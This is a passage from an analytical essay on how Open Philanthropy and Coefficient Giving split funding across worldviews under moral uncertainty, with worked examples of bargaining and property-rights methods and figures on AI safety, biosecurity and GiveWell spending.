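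These disagreements produce four combinations. Karnofsky merged the two long-termist ones, because a funder who wants civilisation to survive and flourish will support much the same work whether or not animals count. That left three worldviews: long-termist, near-termist human-centric and near-termist animal-inclusive.

Coefficient Giving now uses a different set of four:

- **Global Health and Wellbeing** favours evidence and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people.
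- **Global Catastrophic Risk** aims to prevent unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- **Scientific and Technological Progress** favours improvements in discovery and innovation, whose benefits compound.
- **Animal-Inclusive** extends moral concern to other animals.

This list mixes moral disagreements with disagreements about strategy. Two people who care only about human welfare can still disagree about whether a clinic or a laboratory will do more for it.

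### The units problem

Suppose a funder gives 10% credence to the view that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and 90% to the view that it counts for nothing. Averaged across the two views, a chicken counts for 0.1% as much as a human. Open Philanthropy's 2018 update used hypothetical prices of 1,000 improved chicken-years per dollar and one improved human-year per $500. At those prices, a dollar spent on chickens does as much good as improving one human-year, or 500 times as much as a dollar spent on human health.

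The same funder could measure everything in chicken-years. A human-year is then worth 100 chicken-years on the animal-inclusive view and some enormous number, say a billion, on the human-centric view. The weighted average is about 900 million. Since $500 buys either one human-year or 500,000 chicken-years, health charities now do 1,800 times as much good as animal charities. Only the unit has changed, not the funder's beliefs or the prices.

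| Credence in the animal-inclusive view | Result in human-years | Result in chicken-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Chickens win by 500 times | Humans win by 1,800 times |
| 50% | Chickens win by 2,500 times | Humans win by 1,000 times |
| 90% | Chickens win by 4,500 times | Humans win by 200 times |

The choice of unit can determine whether humans or animals dominate: a 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view is enough for animals to dominate if the unit is a human life, while a 10% credence in the human-centric view is enough for humans to dominate if the unit is a chicken's life.

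The choice of unit does not matter when the uncertainty is only about facts. If staff are unsure whether a campaign will free 100 hens or 300, a hen is worth the same either way, so they can average the outcomes in any unit. When the uncertainty is moral, the exchange rate between hens and humans is itself in doubt. Averaging the value of a hen in human terms then gives a very different rate from averaging the value of a human in hen terms.

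Karnofsky found it more natural to measure in human lives. That choice implies that more total value is at stake in the world under the animal-inclusive view, an implication that seemed right to him. But he knew of no clear principle for choosing between the units.

He also described how the problem arises in practice when some people reject the long-termist or animal-inclusive view because they distrust radical conclusions drawn from speculative numbers. If a funder included the probability that these people are right in an expected-value calculation, the speculative numbers would usually still dominate the result. The funder would then be overruling the objectors with the method they distrust.

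### Ways to act without knowing which theory is right

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* compares some of the methods philosophers have proposed for choosing under moral uncertainty, using the case of a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in a theory that favours protecting future generations from climate change. Lloyd supposes that, on each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in the favoured cause as in the other.

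**Following the most credible theory** means giving all the money to health. This method ignores how much is at stake, and its result depends on how the donor counts theories. If she noticed that her health theory had two slightly different versions, with 30% credence in each, the climate theory would become the most credible and all the money would go to climate.

**Maximising expected choiceworthiness** treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given theory. If h is the percentage of the money that goes to health, the choiceworthiness is 5h + (100 − h) = 100 + 4h on the health theory, and h + 5(100 − h) = 500 − 4h on the climate theory. Weighting these by credence gives

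0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

which is highest when health gets everything. If the stakes on the climate theory were more than 1.5 times as large, the climate charities would get everything instead. The method produces a split only if returns diminish or the two sides tie exactly.

Maximizing expected value across moral theories also requires a common unit for comparing them, and it can let a very improbable theory take over. The 2019 draft of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* describes a woman who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. Because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, the tiny chance that she is wrong leads her to devote nearly all her time and money to them. The paper, published in 2024, tests an alternative approach.

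In a **moral parliament**, an idea from Nick Bostrom and others, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. In this example, health would have 60 delegates and climate 40. If they decided by simple majority, the health delegates could give health the whole budget. A split requires rules that give the majority a reason to compromise. For example, if one delegate were drawn at random to decide, the health delegates would face a 40% chance of getting nothing and might prefer to share the money.

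**Bargaining** replaces the vote with a negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a standard result from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is an option's choiceworthiness on each theory, d is what that theory would get if the talks failed, and p is the donor's credence in it. If failed talks would leave each side with its worst outcome, health gains 4h and climate gains 4(100 − h), so the task is to maximise h^0.6 × (100 − h)^0.4. The answer is 60% for health. Multiplying all the values on one theory by a thousand would not change it, so the donor needs no common unit.

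However, the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose that the good done by health spending, as the health theory measures it, rises only with the square root of the money, while the good done by climate spending, as the climate theory measures it, still rises in proportion. Lloyd shows that health's share falls to about half if failed talks are settled by a lottery weighted by credence. If failed talks leave each side with its worst outcome, the same formula gives health 43%. Real negotiators can say what will happen without a deal, but a moral theory doesn't include this information, so the philosopher has to choose what happens when talks fail.

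Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise another difficulty with the bargaining solution. In the simple case, it ranks a 60/40 split and a weighted coin toss for the whole sum equally, but most people who want to divide their donations would not be equally happy to toss a coin. In their draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but they left the choice open in the published paper.

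Under **property rights**, Lloyd's own proposal, each theory has an imaginary agent with a share of the donor's resources equal to the donor's credence in that theory. Each agent spends its share as it likes and can trade with the others. The banker's two agents have nothing to trade, so health gets 60% and climate 40%.

Trade becomes useful when a donor has more than one resource. If acting on one theory mainly takes money and acting on the other takes skilled work, their agents can exchange donations for working hours. They can also pay each other not to do something. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a funder considers migraine research that involves injecting rats with large numbers of chemicals. An agent for the animal-inclusive view could offer the human-centric agent money to fund something else.

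The methods respond very differently if the stakes on the climate theory double:

| Method | Health's share, equal stakes | Health's share, climate stakes doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | 100% | 100% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 100% | 0% |
| Parliament with majority vote | 100% | 100% |
| Bargaining, no diminishing returns | 60% | 60% |
| Property rights, no trade | 60% | 60% |

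Worldview diversification most resembles Lloyd's property rights approach. Lloyd notes that Karnofsky had sketched some of the same ideas in posts from 2016 and 2018, which Lloyd read only after finishing his first draft. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* explores a similar method, in which agents receive resources in proportion to credence and then negotiate.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like proportional splitting, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. They develop a bargaining method that does. A theory built to match an intuition can show that it is coherent, but gives little independent reason to trust the intuition.

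### Agreements between worldviews

Karnofsky's 2016 essay gave a different argument for the same policy. He imagined people with incommensurable values who must agree on how to use resources before any of them knows how much they will have, a condition philosophers call a veil of ignorance. He suggested they might agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more than the others would put some of it into each person's most important causes, up to some point of diminishing returns.

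They might accept because, by his rule of thumb, ten times the money does twice the good. Suppose one of ten people, chosen at random, will receive a fortune. If the winner spends it all on their own cause, each person has a 10% chance of 2 units of good by their own standard, or 0.2 in expectation. If the winner divides it equally among the ten causes, each person is certain of 1 unit. Under the agreement, the winner achieves half as much for their own cause, but before the winner is chosen, everyone can expect five times as much good.

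This argument doesn't require a common unit, because each person compares two outcomes by their own values, but it does require diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, each person could expect 1 unit with or without the agreement, and a risk-neutral person would have no reason to sign. So the ethical argument still depends partly on the economic one, which now ranks below it.

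It is also unclear why an agreement that nobody made should bind a donor who already has the fortune. Karnofsky thought honouring it was the ethical thing to do, and a good general practice for a funder without a solid way to compare its options. A convinced long-termist could reply that the extra good done by ignoring a hypothetical agreement matters more than honouring it.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 update extended the idea to include deals between worldviews. For example, agents representing the long-termist and near-termist views might agree that long-termist buckets get more money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse turns out to be high, and less if it is low.

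Suppose each side starts with $50 million and the risk is equally likely to be found high or low. A long-termist dollar does four times as much good if the risk is high as it does if the risk is low, while a near-termist dollar always does the same amount. The two sides agree to move $18 million to the long-termist bucket if the risk is high, and $22 million to the near-termist bucket if it is low. On average, both sides then do better by their own standards. The near-termist bucket averages $52 million instead of $50 million. The long-termist bucket averages only $48 million but does 20% more good, because it has more money when each dollar does more good.

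Under Karnofsky's fairness agreements, the funder asks what terms the agents would have agreed to before they knew how large the risks were, and then follows those terms using what the funder knows now. He thought this favoured long-termism, because advanced AI seemed to make the present an unusually important time and few other funders were working on such risks.

The weakness is that someone who already knows the answer has to reconstruct what a reasonable person would have expected before looking into the matter. Staff who favour AI safety could set the expected risk low and then find the actual risk surprisingly high, and staff who doubt it could do the reverse. Karnofsky had not settled on how to identify fair terms, but he mentioned several possible rules. One would compensate for what other donors fund. If two worldviews were equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy followed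 one of them, the funder would give more to the other.

### Outlier opportunities

The 2018 update also proposed an "outlier opportunities" principle. A funder that finds two worldviews highly plausible should accept a modest, ordinary loss by the standards of one to achieve an enormous, unusual gain by the standards of the other.

In Karnofsky's example, a funder has $100 million to divide between hen campaigns and GiveWell's charities, at the same hypothetical prices as before. If a chicken-year is worth 0.5% of a human-year, a dollar spent on hens is worth 5 human-years, or 2,500 times as much as a dollar given to the charities. The funder then gets a chance to improve 2 million human-years for $1 million, perhaps through a treatment for a rare disease that nobody else will fund. At 2 human-years per dollar, this does 1,000 times as much good as giving to the charities but only 40% as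 much as the hen campaigns.

A funder that ranks everything on one scale would turn the treatment down, but Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it. The treatment would take only 1% of the hen budget, yet by the human-centric standard it would do ten times as much good as the entire $100 million would do in GiveWell's charities (200,000 human-years).

The principle supports a reserve for exceptional grants more clearly than a permanent budget. Once the rare treatment is funded, the remaining health grants are ordinary, and the principle gives no reason to fund them. Karnofsky suggested that the first money spent under any worldview might itself be an outlier, because it pays for staff who can find the best grants and advise other donors. This could justify a small programme under each worldview, much as option value does, but not a large share of the capital for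 any of them.

Nobody has defined how unusual an opportunity must be to qualify as an outlier. Coefficient Giving does not mention outlier opportunities, the veil of ignorance or fairness agreements in its current case for worldview diversification.

### How much of the disagreement is really about facts

Many disputes between the worldviews can be measured in a common unit. For example, it is very uncertain whether an AI grant saves the lives of people alive today more cheaply than malaria nets do, but the uncertainty is about facts. Open Philanthropy accepted in 2018 that some work on global catastrophic risks might be justified on near-termist, human-centric grounds alone.

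Karnofsky also excluded doubts about animal consciousness from the argument. In his view, whether a hen is conscious in a morally relevant way is an empirical question that a funder should handle with ordinary probabilities. The argument then applies to a smaller set of moral questions, mainly how much a conscious animal's welfare matters and how much it matters that future people exist.

Even on these questions, there might be a common unit. People who become convinced that hens matter do not usually decide that humans matter less than they used to think. If a human life has the same value under both views, the funder should measure in human-years. Using the 2018 prices and a weight of 1%, hen campaigns would then beat health charities at any credence in the animal-inclusive view above 0.02%.

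Coefficient Giving replies that worldviews can differ on what kind of thing matters. One person may value human lives because of reciprocity and shared social bonds, while another values only the welfare those lives contain. Someone who moves from the first view to the second still cares about humans but for a different reason, so they may not care about them to the same degree.

This reply is convincing for someone whose concern for humans rests on relationships, but much weaker for someone who cares about the welfare of both humans and animals and is unsure only how a hen's suffering compares with a person's. That person has little reason to hold the human-centric view beyond distrust of the numbers. Karnofsky was unsure where incommensurability applied and to what extent. He expected to settle on an allocation between the one it implied and the one a single scale implied.

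### What a split by credence takes for granted

A rule that ignores the size of the stakes may look neutral. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on artificial agents unsure which moral theory to follow, uses the name Proportional Say for the principle that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the scale of its values. The paper suggests voting to achieve this, and Coefficient Giving's rule applies the same principle to money.

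But dollars then become the common unit. If two worldviews are equally credible and each gets $50 million, the funding is equal but the results may not be. Suppose $10 million achieves half of the good possible by one worldview's standards, while achieving half by the other's standards takes $90 million. A funder that wanted to satisfy both equally would split the $100 million 10/90 instead of 50/50. Choosing between these ideas of fairness is a value judgement.

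The 2018 plan was not purely proportional to credence either. Karnofsky imagined giving 80% credence to worldview A and 20% to worldview B, with B's opportunities 1,000 times as good if B is correct. He thought this was a reason to give B more than 20% of the funding. But the 1,000 figure makes sense only if the two worldviews share a scale of value. He acknowledged this problem and defended a compromise because he did not know whether a shared scale existed.

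Worldview B gets 20% of the budget, equal to the funder's credence in it, if the worldviews share no common scale, and nearly all of the budget if they do. A funder that thinks these possibilities equally likely and compromises by averaging them would give B about 60%, three times its credence in B. The funder's opinion on an abstract question in philosophy would then affect the budget more than its opinion of the worldviews themselves.

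It is also unclear what credence means here. In 2018 Karnofsky proposed something like the probability that a person would endorse a worldview as correct after extensive reflection, which suggests that the worldviews are rival answers to one question. Coefficient Giving now says there is often no clear way to call one worldview "more correct" than another, yet it allocates money according to how credible or well supported it finds each one. If no worldview is more correct, "credible" must mean something else, such as how strongly the staff and donors are drawn to a worldview. That is closer to a preference than to a probability, though it may still be a reasonable basis for spending a donor's money.

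### How the number of worldviews affects the split

In 2018 Karnofsky considered dividing the money equally among worldviews, which he called "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty". The shares would then depend on how the staff drew up the list. His four original combinations would have given long-termists half of the money, because two of the four were long-termist. Merging those two would have cut their share to a third. If Coefficient Giving divided its money equally among its current four worldviews, Global Catastrophic Risk would get a quarter.

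Splitting by credence solves this in theory. If staff have 40% credence in long-termism, its total share is 40% whether they treat it as one worldview or as two with 20% each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the bargaining solution has the same property, which the rule of following the most credible theory lacks.

People's credences may depend on how the worldviews are listed. Lloyd describes savers who, when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while otherwise similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. He suspects this is a bias, but finds that his own intuition in favour of proportional giving survives reflection much better. Staff could check for the same bias by assigning credences on several different lists of worldviews and seeing whether the totals agree.

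The result can also depend on which decisions the funder makes together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a woman has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to prevent extinction or to help homeless people. The donation matters far more under utilitarianism, and the killing matters far more under common-sense morality. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she should refuse to kill and give the money to prevent extinction, because each theory then determines the choice that matters most under it.

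A foundation faces a similar choice when it allocates money and staff. If it splits each in proportion to its credence in each worldview, the long-termist worldview gets the same share of both. But AI grants need more staff time per dollar than grants to GiveWell's charities. If the foundation allocated money and staff together, it could give the long-termist worldview more grantmakers in exchange for part of its budget, and the result might be better by both worldviews' standards.

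## How AI's share is set

A funder that divides its money by credence still has to choose the percentages. Open Philanthropy published a tentative set in January 2018. Coefficient Giving has not published new ones and says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews.

The 2018 percentages applied to capital, meaning all the money that Tuna and Moskovitz would give over the years, rather than to each year's grants. A cause could be entitled to half of the capital and still get far less than half of the grants for a decade, with the rest of its money kept for later.

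### The plan of 2018

| Purpose | Tentative allocation |
|---|---|
| Long-termist causes | At least 50% of capital |
| Straightforward charity | About 10% of capital |
| Policy work | At least $50 million a year for about five years |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year for about five years |
| Farm animal welfare | A substantial amount, no less than before, with growth undecided |

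The purposes overlap, so a grant for pandemic research could count towards both the scientific minimum and the long-termist half. The plan also left up to 40% of the capital unassigned.

Karnofsky did not derive the 50% from a formula. His intuitions leaned against the main moral premise of long-termism, that creating happy future people matters a great deal. But he thought there was an "easily over 10%" chance that he would eventually change his mind and conclude that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than the lives it saves today. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, a 10% chance of a trillionfold difference still makes the long-termist view about 100 billion times as important, so it would get all the money. The other half stayed out of long-termist giving because Karnofsky was reluctant to rank all grants on one scale.

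The fairness agreements he imagined between worldviews also favoured giving long-termism a large share, but AI was only one candidate for this money. Open Philanthropy also listed biosecurity, preventing war between major powers, and improving government decision-making.

The minimums for policy and science had practical purposes. A funder that already employs good scientific advisers can quickly recognise promising research for any worldview. Karnofsky thought that in some policy causes a funder had to spend about $20 million a year to attract the best staff and grantees. He stated these minimums in dollars, so they became less important as the organisation grew. Together they came to $100 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

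The plan also favoured causes that already had staff. Specialists got fairly stable budgets, and Open Philanthropy intended to spread large cuts over several years. This protected grantees from sudden changes of opinion among its leaders, but a cause could also keep its funding for some time after the case for it had weakened.

### Straightforward charity

Karnofsky reserved about 10% of the capital for giving that clearly helps people in need, judged by simple reasoning with no exotic claims and little risk of self-deception. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter version of the plan for general readers, calls this "direct aid". In practice it meant following GiveWell's recommendations.

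Money in the human-centric, near-termist bucket would not necessarily have gone to work such as malaria nets. A funder who cares only about people alive today might still conclude that AI safety saves the most lives, and could then give nets nothing. The reserve guaranteed nets some funding regardless of how the other calculations came out.

Karnofsky admitted he had no fully satisfying argument for the reserve. He tended to trust people more when they made a real sacrifice to help others in a way anyone could understand, and he thought a version of himself who knew less about AI would distrust a funder that made no such sacrifice. The other members of the organisation's board mostly didn't share this reasoning but agreed with the conclusion. He wrote that they would probably have agreed they should worry much more about self-deception without the reserve, since so many of the organisation's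 causes had become so ambitious. One of those board members was Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, which stood to direct the money.

The reserve limits the damage if the ambitious reasoning turns out to be wrong, because some of the money still does good. It cannot stop staff from deceiving themselves about AI. If they overrate an AI grant, they will overrate it just as much while 10% of the money goes to nets. Under Karnofsky's ratio, taking 10% away from the favourite cause reduces the good done there by only about 3%.

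A reserve of this kind is a minimum. If other buckets already sent 7% of the capital to GiveWell's charities, the straightforward charity bucket would add only 3% to reach 10%. Karnofsky thought that a reserve below 1% would clearly be too small, and that one above 50% would clearly be too large if bolder grants seemed likely to do far more good.

For 2017, Open Philanthropy split the 10% in half. One half was 5% of each year's total giving, because a funder can't show continuing commitment with a donation it made long ago. The other was 5% of all capital, which GiveWell could spend at a pace it chose. If total capital were a hypothetical $10 billion, this flexible half would be $500 million. Ignoring investment returns, GiveWell could spend it at any rate from $100 million a year, which would use it up in five years, to less than $10 million a year, which would make it last more than fifty.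 GiveWell chose a rate close to the fast end. After subtracting other support for GiveWell and checking that the change from the previous year was not too abrupt, Open Philanthropy arrived at $75 million for the top charities.

Staff still disagree about whether safer giving deserves extra credit. When Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations, Berger thought these safer grants had modest additional value as another form of worldview diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, thought ordinary cost-effectiveness already accounted for their value.

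### How each bucket sets its bar

Before 2018, Open Philanthropy used a single benchmark to decide whether to make a grant now or keep the money. The plan gave each bucket its own benchmark. Staff compare a grant with the last dollar the same bucket would otherwise spend, now or in the future, judging both by that bucket's standard. A last-dollar estimate is a guess at how much good that dollar would do.

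Suppose a long-termist bucket holds $1 billion, and its staff find these opportunities in one year:

| Opportunity | Room for money | Good per dollar, by the long-termist standard |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI grants | $60 million | 8 |
| Best biosecurity grants | $30 million | 6 |
| Further AI grants | $40 million | 4 |
| Further biosecurity grants | $50 million | 3 |

The staff expect that in ten years the bucket's last dollar will do 2.5 units of good. If investments double in value by then, a dollar saved today will do 5 units, so a grant made now must do at least 5 per dollar. The staff spend $90 million on the best AI and biosecurity grants and save the rest, and AI gets two-thirds of the year's money.

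If somebody then discovers a much better way to prevent malaria, nothing in this table changes, because malaria grants come from another bucket. A better way to prevent pandemics would matter a great deal, because AI and biosecurity compete for the same money. A funder can therefore pay for both bed nets and AI research without deciding which does more good. But the funder can't use these bars to choose the size of the buckets, because each bar uses a different unit.

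Global health grants have to meet a published bar. Dividing the bar by 100 gives how many times as much good a grant must do as cash given to someone who earns $500 a year. The bar was about 2,000x, or 20 times as much good as cash, until July 2026, when it was cut to about 1,000x, or 10 times as much. That returned it to its 2022–23 level.

Lowering a bar brings in more grants in some causes than in others. If returns are logarithmic, a funder that halves its bar should spend twice as much. Under the curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's grants in 2021, it should spend more than six times as much. Coefficient Giving says GiveWell's returns still fall more slowly than its own, partly because GiveWell funds the delivery of health programmes, which are easier to expand than research or advocacy. Coefficient Giving's 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations rose from $175 million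 to $1 billion, a factor of 5.7. The close match with the 2021 curve is probably partly coincidence, because that curve covered all of GiveWell's money, not just one donor's.

Even after the increase, Coefficient Giving's bar was lower than GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving estimated that its 1,000x was about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell required 6x. By that estimate, a marginal dollar did about a quarter less good in Coefficient Giving's own health programmes than in GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving planned to raise its bar or send GiveWell more money if the gap remained.

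Coefficient Giving publishes a figure for what a health grant must achieve, but it does not appear to publish a comparable one for AI. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the last dollar spent on AI does as much good as the last dollar spent on biosecurity.

### What AI has received

| Year | Total giving | AI | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than $170 million | — | — | About $70 million |
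| 2024 | More than $650 million | $168 million | $30 million | $87 million |
| 2025 | More than $1 billion | $351 million | $65 million | — |
| 2026 | — | On track for more than $1 billion | More than $150 million by September | $1 billion committed |

The 2018 figures come from Karnofsky's review of that year, and the 2024 total from an online encyclopedia entry, *Coefficient Giving*. That total is plausible because Berger reported that giving grew by more than 50% in 2025 to pass $1 billion. The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving. A dash means these sources give no figure.

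AI's share of spending was at most about 26% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and AI accounted for roughly half of the growth in total spending between those years. Spending on AI and biosecurity both roughly doubled, so AI did not grow at biosecurity's expense. AI got between five and six times as much as biosecurity in each year.

AI and biosecurity together made up about 30% of the total in 2024 and 42% in 2025, below the 50% envisioned in the 2018 plan. But the plan covered only Tuna and Moskovitz's money, which was roughly $800 million of the 2025 total. If all the AI and biosecurity money came from their foundation, Good Ventures, these causes got about half of what it gave that year, close to the plan's minimum. Some of that money probably came from other donors, which would make the true share somewhat lower.

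One year of grants is a poor test of the plan, because a cause that is ready for money will look favoured until the others catch up. In 2018, GiveWell's recommendations got up to 41% of the money, although straightforward charity was supposed to get about 10% of the capital. Open Philanthropy had decided that year to hold money in reserve, mostly for long-termist work that was not ready to absorb it.

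These reviews also include no yearly total for farm animal welfare or for global health as a whole, so AI funding cannot be compared properly with either. The AI figure covers technical safety, security and building the field, and may leave out some policy grants. The organisation counts commitments, some of which pay for several years of work. For example, its recent $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks progress in AI, lasts three years.

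AI's share for 2026 could depend on whether commitments or only grants are counted. When Reid announced new funding for GiveWell on 30 November, he reported that only about $373 million of that year's money had gone to specific grants. If AI gets exactly $1 billion, biosecurity $150 million and all other programmes $500 million, AI's share is 38% counting the whole $1 billion for GiveWell, and 49% counting only the GiveWell grants made by 30 November.

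### Who decides

In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to have interested staff write down how they would each divide the money, discuss their differences and produce a summary with the median answers. The exercise was meant to inform Good Ventures' funders, who would make the final decision and did not have to follow the median.

The funders' wishes still matter, as Reid's latest announcement shows. Reid committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and attributed the increase mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna's desire to give faster. In July, Coefficient Giving had said it made the earlier increase mainly because it expected more future funding, and it listed the couple's preference for speed as only the third factor. The staff found reasons to support both decisions. But a preference for speed also affects how money is split between causes, because money moves faster to those that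 can absorb it with little staff time. Coefficient Giving gave this as one reason for sending so much to GiveWell.

The couple share formal power with Coefficient Giving's board. According to GiveWell, the board approved the original 2026 allocation on 8 December 2025. Tuna chairs the board, so its approval is not a fully independent check on her.

The staff who advise the funders have also changed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy set out to build a team to examine the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes, such as the probability of transformative AI by 2036. Berger reported that several of the longest-serving AI strategy researchers left in 2025, including Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, and that rebuilding an AI research team was a possible priority for 2026. Without such a team, funders will have less research with which to challenge their first impressions.

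Outside donors supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 and more in 2025, and their choices weaken any central plan for dividing it. If many choose global health, AI's share of the total falls even though concern about AI hasn't.

Good Ventures could cancel out other donors' choices. Suppose it plans to spend $10 million on lead poisoning, and another donor adds $10 million. If Good Ventures then moves its own $10 million to AI, lead poisoning gets no more than before, and the donor has in effect paid for AI research. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy admitted that it had no clear principles for handling this problem beyond being open with donors about the risks and safeguards in each case. Leaving Good Ventures' plans unchanged would respect the donor's wishes, but if returns to lead work fall quickly, it would also pass up better uses of the money.

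Money can also move between causes in the other direction. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), profits from AI and biosecurity investments will help to pay for mosquito nets. The buckets therefore determine how the organisation spends its money more than where the money comes from.

### The question of spending faster

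In early 2025 Berger said that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster as AI advanced was a central and open question. The answer depended partly on whether his staff could find enough good grants.

The invented long-termist bucket shows why the date of transformative AI matters. Its bar was 5, because a dollar saved for ten years would do 5 units of good. If there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives within those ten years, and money saved until then can do nothing to make it safer, a saved dollar does only 2.5 units of good on average. Every grant in the table then passes, and the bucket spends $180 million that year instead of $90 million. AI gets $100 million instead of $60 million, but its share falls from 67% to 56% because the lower bar also lets in more biosecurity grants.

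In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because his staff's time might be better spent creating organisations that could use large sums later. By September, his organisation was on track to almost triple its AI giving, because transformative AI seemed closer and many new donors might soon arrive. Grantees need time to hire and plan, so funding them now can prepare them to use the new donors' money.

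Berger of Coefficient Giving projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which Stan reported was four or five times the Gates Foundation's yearly spending. The projection was based on a model that assumed Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public. Coefficient Giving said Good Ventures' own assets had also grown by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025.

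Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) then announced that giving across the whole health portfolio would also speed up in 2026–27. AI was a secondary reason. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less aid, so the same money may do more good before that happens. If the new donors arrive, they will also pay for many of the cheapest ways to save lives, leaving less cost-effective ones for later.

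The answer to Berger's question was to spend faster on nearly everything, so AI's share may not grow. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving have promised $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027, plus $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. If AI spending stays near $1 billion, GiveWell's recommendations will get considerably more than AI in 2027.

The commitment to GiveWell also looks large beside the 2018 plan, which set aside 10% for straightforward charity. The $4.5 billion promised for 2026 through 2028 is about a fifth of the roughly $21 billion that Forbes India counted in Moskovitz's fortune and the foundation in late 2025. This is consistent with the plan, because the 10% was a minimum and the health bucket can fund the same charities on their merits. The couple's wealth may also have grown since.

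Even the faster pace is slow if transformative AI is close. At $1 billion a year, and ignoring investment returns, AI work would take more than ten years to spend $10.5 billion, half of the $21 billion. To spend it within five years, the organisation would have to double its 2026 rate. Biosecurity and other long-termist causes would take some of that money, but at their current size they would not change the result much.

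Spending it all quickly could also be a mistake. Coefficient Giving warned that much of the future funding it expects depends on very volatile assets and may never appear. If it spends heavily now and the new donors don't come, grantees that have expanded could face sudden cuts. Transformative AI might also arrive later than expected. A funder with money left could then pay for research on systems that nobody can study yet.

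### Limits of principle and limits of practice

Open Philanthropy limited AI funding by reserving money for other worldviews and by refusing AI grants that fell below the long-termist bar. If the reserve for other worldviews had been the main constraint, the AI programme would have run out of money before it had funded all the good grants, but most of the evidence suggests that it did not.

In 2018 Karnofsky described long-termist work as "less shovel-ready" than near-termist work, and chose to keep money back for it. The obstacles Berger later named, such as trouble with hiring, were also practical. None of this required a smaller share of the capital for AI, because the organisation had the money but did not yet have enough people or projects to use it well.

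The rise in AI spending since 2024, which was about sixfold, supports this explanation. Coefficient Giving changed how its staff worked, but published no new division between worldviews before the rise. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. One $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. The money was to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that draws leading mathematicians into AI safety. Staff also made larger grants, and most of the organisation's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

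Larger grants help because staff time is still the main limit. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the organisation routinely hires fewer people than it planned in a hiring round. If each grantmaker directs $30 million a year, as a new one is expected to, spending $1 billion a year takes about 33 of them. If each grant were twice as large and took the same amount of work, it would take about 17. But a grantmaker who spends less time on each decision will also catch fewer bad projects, and mistakes on larger grants waste more money.

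The funding bar also affects AI's share. Coefficient Giving says it still turns down many good AI proposals. Staff have already spent time on some of these, so a staff shortage can't be the only reason. The organisation must believe that it can do more good by saving the money for later or spending it on other grants. More grantmakers would help it find projects above the bar, but it could also fund more of the projects it has already found by lowering the bar.

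## Animal welfare against global health: a test of consistency

Animal welfare and global health are the easiest pair of causes in which to check whether Coefficient Giving divides its money coherently, because researchers have estimated how many years of life a dollar improves or saves for chickens and people. Nobody can quantify what the organisation's last dollar for AI achieves.

### How far the chicken figures have fallen

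In 2016, malaria nets cost about $100 for each year of human life saved, and cage-free campaigns cost about one cent for each year a hen was kept out of a cage. If a hen's year counted as much as a human's, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Karnofsky thought the true ratio between the values of those years was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two causes were about equally good.

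Coefficient Giving's health programmes now pay up to $100 for a healthy year, so the price of helping people has hardly changed. Helping chickens looks much more expensive than it did. Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in health and wellbeing, explained why in a reply to *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (Simnegar, 2023). The 2016 figure was a quick calculation based on the first successes of several American campaigns, and Open Philanthropy had since funded many of the strongest opportunities.

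Oehlsen compared current grants with a 2019 estimate by the researcher Saulius Simcikas that corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 chicken-years per dollar, with an average of about 41. She judged the marginal grant to be about a fifth as cost-effective as that average, or roughly 8 chicken-years per dollar. The 2016 figures imply 400 chicken-years per dollar (200 hens for two years each), so the estimate has fallen to about a fiftieth of what it was.

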